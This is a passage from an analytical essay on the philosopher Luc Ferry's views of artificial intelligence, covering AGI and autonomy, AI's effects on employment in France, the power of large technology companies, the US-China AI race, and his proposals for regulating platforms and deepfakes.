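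The proofs also don't amount to AGI, which has to cover the whole range of cognitive work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. The best agent a year earlier scored 2.5%.

### Between Alexandre and Andler

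The French surgeon and essayist Laurent Alexandre makes the kind of forecast that Ferry avoids. According to the notes to the podcast episode *Laurent Alexandre and the Exponential Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, he said at a dinner debate in January 2025 that advanced AI would be a thousand times as intelligent as humans within a decade. He relied partly on an estimate that AI was gaining one IQ point every 4.5 days, which would add about 810 points in ten years. But an IQ score only ranks a person against other people, with 100 as the average, so it is unclear what a score of 900 or a thousandfold difference in intelligence would mean.

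Alexandre has since predicted that AI will overtake almost every human being in 2027. His numbers are shaky, but he concludes that people should not let AI improve itself without supervision or make decisions without permission. Ferry's argument leaves this conclusion out, and both rules would make sense even for a machine that feels nothing.

Daniel Andler, a philosopher of cognitive science, and Mehdi Khamassi, a researcher in robotics and neuroscience, are much more cautious in *IA, quo vadis* (2025). They think that AGI does not exist yet and perhaps never will, although they foresee more powerful AI. Their history of the field helps to explain why AI research pursues ability without consciousness. The founders hoped to build intelligence in the full human sense. When this proved too hard, researchers set aside consciousness, understanding and emotion, and divided the remaining work into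 separate tasks with one program for each. The AGI movement reversed the division into tasks but still left out consciousness.

Some of their evidence is out of date. They cite ChatGPT's answer that if five shirts take five hours to dry in the sun, thirty take thirty hours. They also put the average error rate of language models at around 20%, and argue that a model can't do a task too unlike the examples in its training. The proofs of 2026 count against that last claim, since nobody had a solution to put in the training data. Their remark that AI supplies tools for professionals, but not professionals themselves, was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now, when an agent can complete two in five freelance projects to a professional standard.

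Andler and Khamassi's argument about autonomy has lasted better. They say a general intelligence must be able to set its own goals and organise its actions to reach them, because it has to find new problems as well as solve existing ones. Ferry said in 2025 that AI will always depend on its programmers and their prompts. If both claims are true and concern the same kind of autonomy, AGI is impossible, and Ferry's doubt would extend to what machines can do as well as whether they can be conscious.

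"Setting goals" probably has two different senses here. A company can tell an agent to find a new drug and let it decide which diseases to study, which experiments to run and which of its results to examine further. The agent would then set the goals that research requires, but its ultimate purpose would still come from the company. Ferry's objection concerns that ultimate purpose, so he can deny that the agent is free and still expect it to outperform all of the company's chemists.

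## Which AI risks does Ferry consider real?

Ferry thinks an AI's purposes always come from people, so the risks he takes seriously are mostly about what people will do with it. In his Goiânia lecture, he said the discussion should centre on the differing views of the people who program these tools and on how others direct their use (O Popular, 2025). If AI is a tool, it has an owner whom a government can regulate, and its use may cost people their jobs. Weak AI is enough to cause the problems Ferry has warned about: unemployment, the power of the largest technology companies, the dominance of the United States and China, and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI.

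### Work in the 2019 lecture

Ferry began his São Paulo lecture with the "collaborative economy" of Uber and Airbnb. He said AI lets amateurs compete with professionals, since an Uber driver can now follow the navigation app Waze instead of learning the city's streets. In his view this economy is not collaborative at all. Hotel owners complain that they must pay taxes and staff, meet fire regulations and provide access for disabled guests, while people who rent out a room do none of this. A family with a spare room and an unemployed son replies that the state should leave them alone.

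Ferry thought both sides had a good case, like Antigone and the king of Thebes in Sophocles' play, who disagree about whether to bury her brother, a traitor. If he is right, a government settling such a dispute has to decide how much protection the hotels deserve and how much freedom the family deserves, because neither side is simply in the wrong.

He expected self-driving vehicles to put taxi and lorry drivers out of work, along with people who operate trains and boats. Airliners would always need a pilot on board, but only one, so airlines would employ far fewer. Even so, he told the audience not to believe in the end of work. Thomé reports that he cited the mobile phone as his reason. France had 67 million inhabitants and more than 80 million mobile subscriptions, although nobody had carried such a device 25 years earlier. Phones had created millions of jobs worldwide, and he concluded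 that job creation "has no end".

The example shows that people who count only the jobs a technology destroys will underestimate future employment, because they can't list products that nobody has invented yet. But it doesn't show that people will do the new work. Phone companies needed human engineers, shop assistants and assembly workers because no machine could do those jobs at the time. If AI can learn a new job as quickly as a person can, a new product may create plenty of work without creating many jobs for people. The phone jobs were also spread across the world, so they do little to help a French worker who has lost a job.

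Ferry also opposed a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, working or not. He said it would produce an atrocious society, the worst we can imagine. Thomé gives no further reason, but Ferry's 2025 remark that losing rewarding work harms people's identity and place in society suggests one. A basic income would replace their wage but not their identity or place in society. Supporters could answer that it doesn't stop anyone from working, and that a driver who has lost his job needs money while he looks for another.

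### His change of mind

The title of Ferry's 2025 book asks whether AI will bring a "grand remplacement" ("great replacement") or complementarity. The French far right uses the phrase for the claim that immigrants are replacing the native population, but Ferry applies it to machines replacing workers. The publisher's description raises the prospect of companies without employees and ends by asking how to "ward off fear by organising AI-human complementarity". That question implies that complementarity is possible but that someone has to organise it.

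Economists call two things complements when more of one makes the other more valuable. Cheap AI diagnosis might increase demand for surgeons, because doctors would find more tumours early enough to remove, but reduce demand for people who only read scans. Complementarity can be temporary. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which a human and a computer play as a team, and for some years the best teams beat the best computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing.

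By November 2025 Ferry was much more pessimistic than he had been in São Paulo. He acknowledged that AI would create jobs, but said they would require a high level of education and specialisation, like those in programming and cybersecurity. He said these new jobs would "not compensate" for the scale of the change in the jobs AI replaced. He added that robots don't go on strike, which gives employers another reason to prefer them.

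There may be too few new jobs, which contradicts the lesson Ferry drew from the mobile phone. A separate problem is that the new jobs may not suit the people who need them, since a 55-year-old lorry driver can't easily become a cybersecurity expert. The phone example doesn't cover this second problem, which better training could partly solve.

The occupations Ferry saw as threatened had changed too. In 2019 he talked mostly about drivers and pilots. O Popular's report of the 2025 lecture mentions factory robots, translation, medical diagnosis, legal work, journalism, literature and the visual arts. Adriano da Rocha Lima, the state official whose department promoted the event, had told O Popular (2025) that AI would free people from routine tasks that need little creativity, but Ferry expected it to take away many rewarding occupations as well.

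He still thought people would be irreplaceable in caring for and educating children, in creative activities and in some manual skills. Creative work hardly seems safe if literature and the visual arts are under threat, but he may have meant that people will go on creating even if fewer of them can make a living from it. According to O Popular, he also proposed steering children towards professions that make the most of human relationships.

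That advice depends partly on his view of consciousness. A parent may want a nanny who really cares about the child, which a machine cannot do if it cannot feel. But Ferry also says that machines may imitate emotion perfectly, so his argument applies only to jobs in which the customer wants real feeling and will pay for it. It does not apply to work such as translating contracts, where the translator's feelings don't matter to the customer.

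In *Four Scenarios for a Post-Work World*, a May column for Le Figaro, Ferry (2026) considered four ways the world could change if AI assistants and smart robots eliminated 90% of jobs, as Bill Gates predicts. The column is conditional, so it doesn't show that Ferry expects this to happen. But in 2019 he had dismissed the idea that work would end, and by 2026 he thought it worth a column. Job losses on that scale would also make basic income harder to reject, since most people would have no wage.

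### The employment evidence of 2026

AI had not yet destroyed employment in France by July 2026, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'intelligence artificielle n'a pas (encore) détruit l'emploi en France* (2026). Technology companies were cutting jobs, young graduates were struggling and 62% of French people were worried, but the latest economic studies were more nuanced than the public's fears.

The number of layoffs that companies attribute to AI, which some people use to measure its effect, depends on what the companies choose to say. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because investors like to hear that it is becoming more efficient, or it may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. The number also leaves out jobs that disappear without layoffs, as when a law firm stops recruiting graduates because a program now does their research.

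Some of the most alarming numbers measure exposure to automation rather than job losses. At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, a speaker pointed out that a study associated with the loss of five million jobs had estimated the share of tasks that machines could do, without allowing for any effect on demand. The same speaker cited a 2023 OECD estimate that 27% of French jobs were at high risk of replacement, which is also a measure of exposure.

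Demand can make a large difference. Suppose ten translators work for an agency and AI takes over 30% of the work on each document. If the number of documents stays the same, the agency needs only seven translators. But if lower prices bring in more customers, it needs

10 × 0.7 × D

translators, where D is the new number of documents divided by the old one. At D = 1.43, all ten keep their jobs. If AI takes over 95% of the work, however, demand would have to grow twentyfold.

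SKEMA Publika's *IA et Travail* (2026), from a French business school's think tank, also shifts the debate from threatened jobs to changing tasks. It warns that AI will not "augment" every employee, so complementarity may help some workers and leave others behind.

French evidence up to summer 2026 fits Ferry's optimism of 2019 better than his warning of 2025, at least for total employment. But he gave no date for the warning, so it may still come true. His forecast about pilots has not come true so far, as airliners still fly with two. In 2025, the EU's aviation safety agency concluded that there was not enough evidence that leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise would be as safe as having both there.

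### Companies richer than states

If machines do more of the work, more of the income goes to whoever owns them. Ferry raised the question of ownership in the 2023 article, while defending transhumanism against critics who distrust the companies that fund it. He named the American companies Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, and the Chinese companies Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei. He called them monstrous oligopolies, richer and more powerful than most states, and feared they could bypass national politics to extend their domination over the world.

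The claim about wealth is roughly right for the largest companies. Apple's 2023 sales were about $383 billion, more than the annual output of most countries. Power is harder to compare, because a state can pass laws and levy taxes and a company can't. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that Apple owed Ireland €13 billion in back taxes. Ireland had sided with Apple in the case because it wanted to keep attracting multinationals. Ferry's worry therefore seems justified for a small country acting alone, but less so for a bloc as large as the EU.

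Ferry wrote that he had always defended economic liberalism because it is the only system that produces wealth. But he wants the state to define the common good, because he thinks private interests dominate civil society, while the state embodies the general interest, or at least should. He therefore deeply distrusts private companies that grow powerful enough to escape political control.

These views fit together. A company that replaces 500 employees with software counts the wages it saves, but not the harm to the town where those people live. Its rivals have a reason to do the same, because they have to compete with it. Only a government can make all of them take such harm into account, and it can't if companies can ignore the government.

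### The United States and China

At the end of the 2019 lecture, Ferry said only two countries were involved in the new industrial revolution. He said, in a line he attributed to General de Gaulle, that the Chinese and the Americans are the meat and the rest of us are the vegetables. He called this very dangerous.

Ferry didn't spell out the danger in Thomé's report, but his other concerns suggest what it might be. Suppose an American company replaces the taxi drivers of Lyon with self-driving cars. France pays the drivers' unemployment benefits, while much of the profit goes abroad. To change how the cars operate, the French government has to negotiate with a company whose engineers and headquarters are in another country. The same would be true of a French hospital that relied on a Chinese diagnostic system.

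His description of the AI race still largely holds. In late 2026 the strongest public models are American, and the best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese. But Europe has a significant role too. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and the French company Mistral develops its own language models. European governments can also set conditions for access to a market of about 450 million people.

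### His proposals for regulation

In Goiânia, Ferry said governments urgently need to end anonymous accounts on social networks, make platforms jointly liable for what circulates on them, and require people to label content made with AI. He also spoke of crimes that exploit how hard it is to tell a simulation from reality.

Suppose a fraudster posts a fake video in which a well-known doctor recommends a worthless cancer drug. Under the first rule, the fraudster would have to label it, but he probably won't, since the fraud depends on people believing the video. The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a similar duty to disclose deepfakes, and it will work better on advertisers and newspapers than on criminals. Under the second rule, the police could identify the fraudster. Under joint liability, the doctor could also claim damages from the platform, which would give it a reason to remove such videos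 quickly.

Ending anonymity is the most questionable of these proposals. South Korea began requiring large websites to verify their users' identities in 2007. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular sites, and the following year the country's Constitutional Court struck the rule down, finding no clear drop in illegal posts. Anonymity also protects employees who expose wrongdoing and people who live under repressive governments. A milder rule would let people post under false names but allow courts to order platforms to identify them. Joint liability has a drawback too, because a platform that fears lawsuits may delete lawful posts.

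The three measures are oddly narrow given Ferry's concerns. They could make platforms more accountable, but they wouldn't help a translator who has lost her job or make France less dependent on American models. They also don't limit what an AI agent may do without permission, although an agent can cause harm without being conscious. In Goiânia, his main suggestion for addressing unemployment was to guide children towards different careers, which can't help people already in mid-career.

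### If he were wrong about consciousness

Almost all of these concerns would remain if machines turned out to be conscious. A lorry driver who loses his job to a self-driving lorry is out of work whether or not the lorry is conscious. Machine consciousness also wouldn't change how well deepfakes deceive people or how much power a company has from owning the best models.

If machines could feel, the jobs Ferry considers safest would be less safe. Parents would have one less reason to insist on a human nanny if a machine could really care about their child. His remark that robots don't go on strike might no longer hold either, since a robot that suffered at work might have good reason to strike. Because Ferry thinks AI is a tool, he can ask who should own it without asking whether anyone should. If it could suffer, governments would have to consider its interests as well as those of the people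 it replaced.
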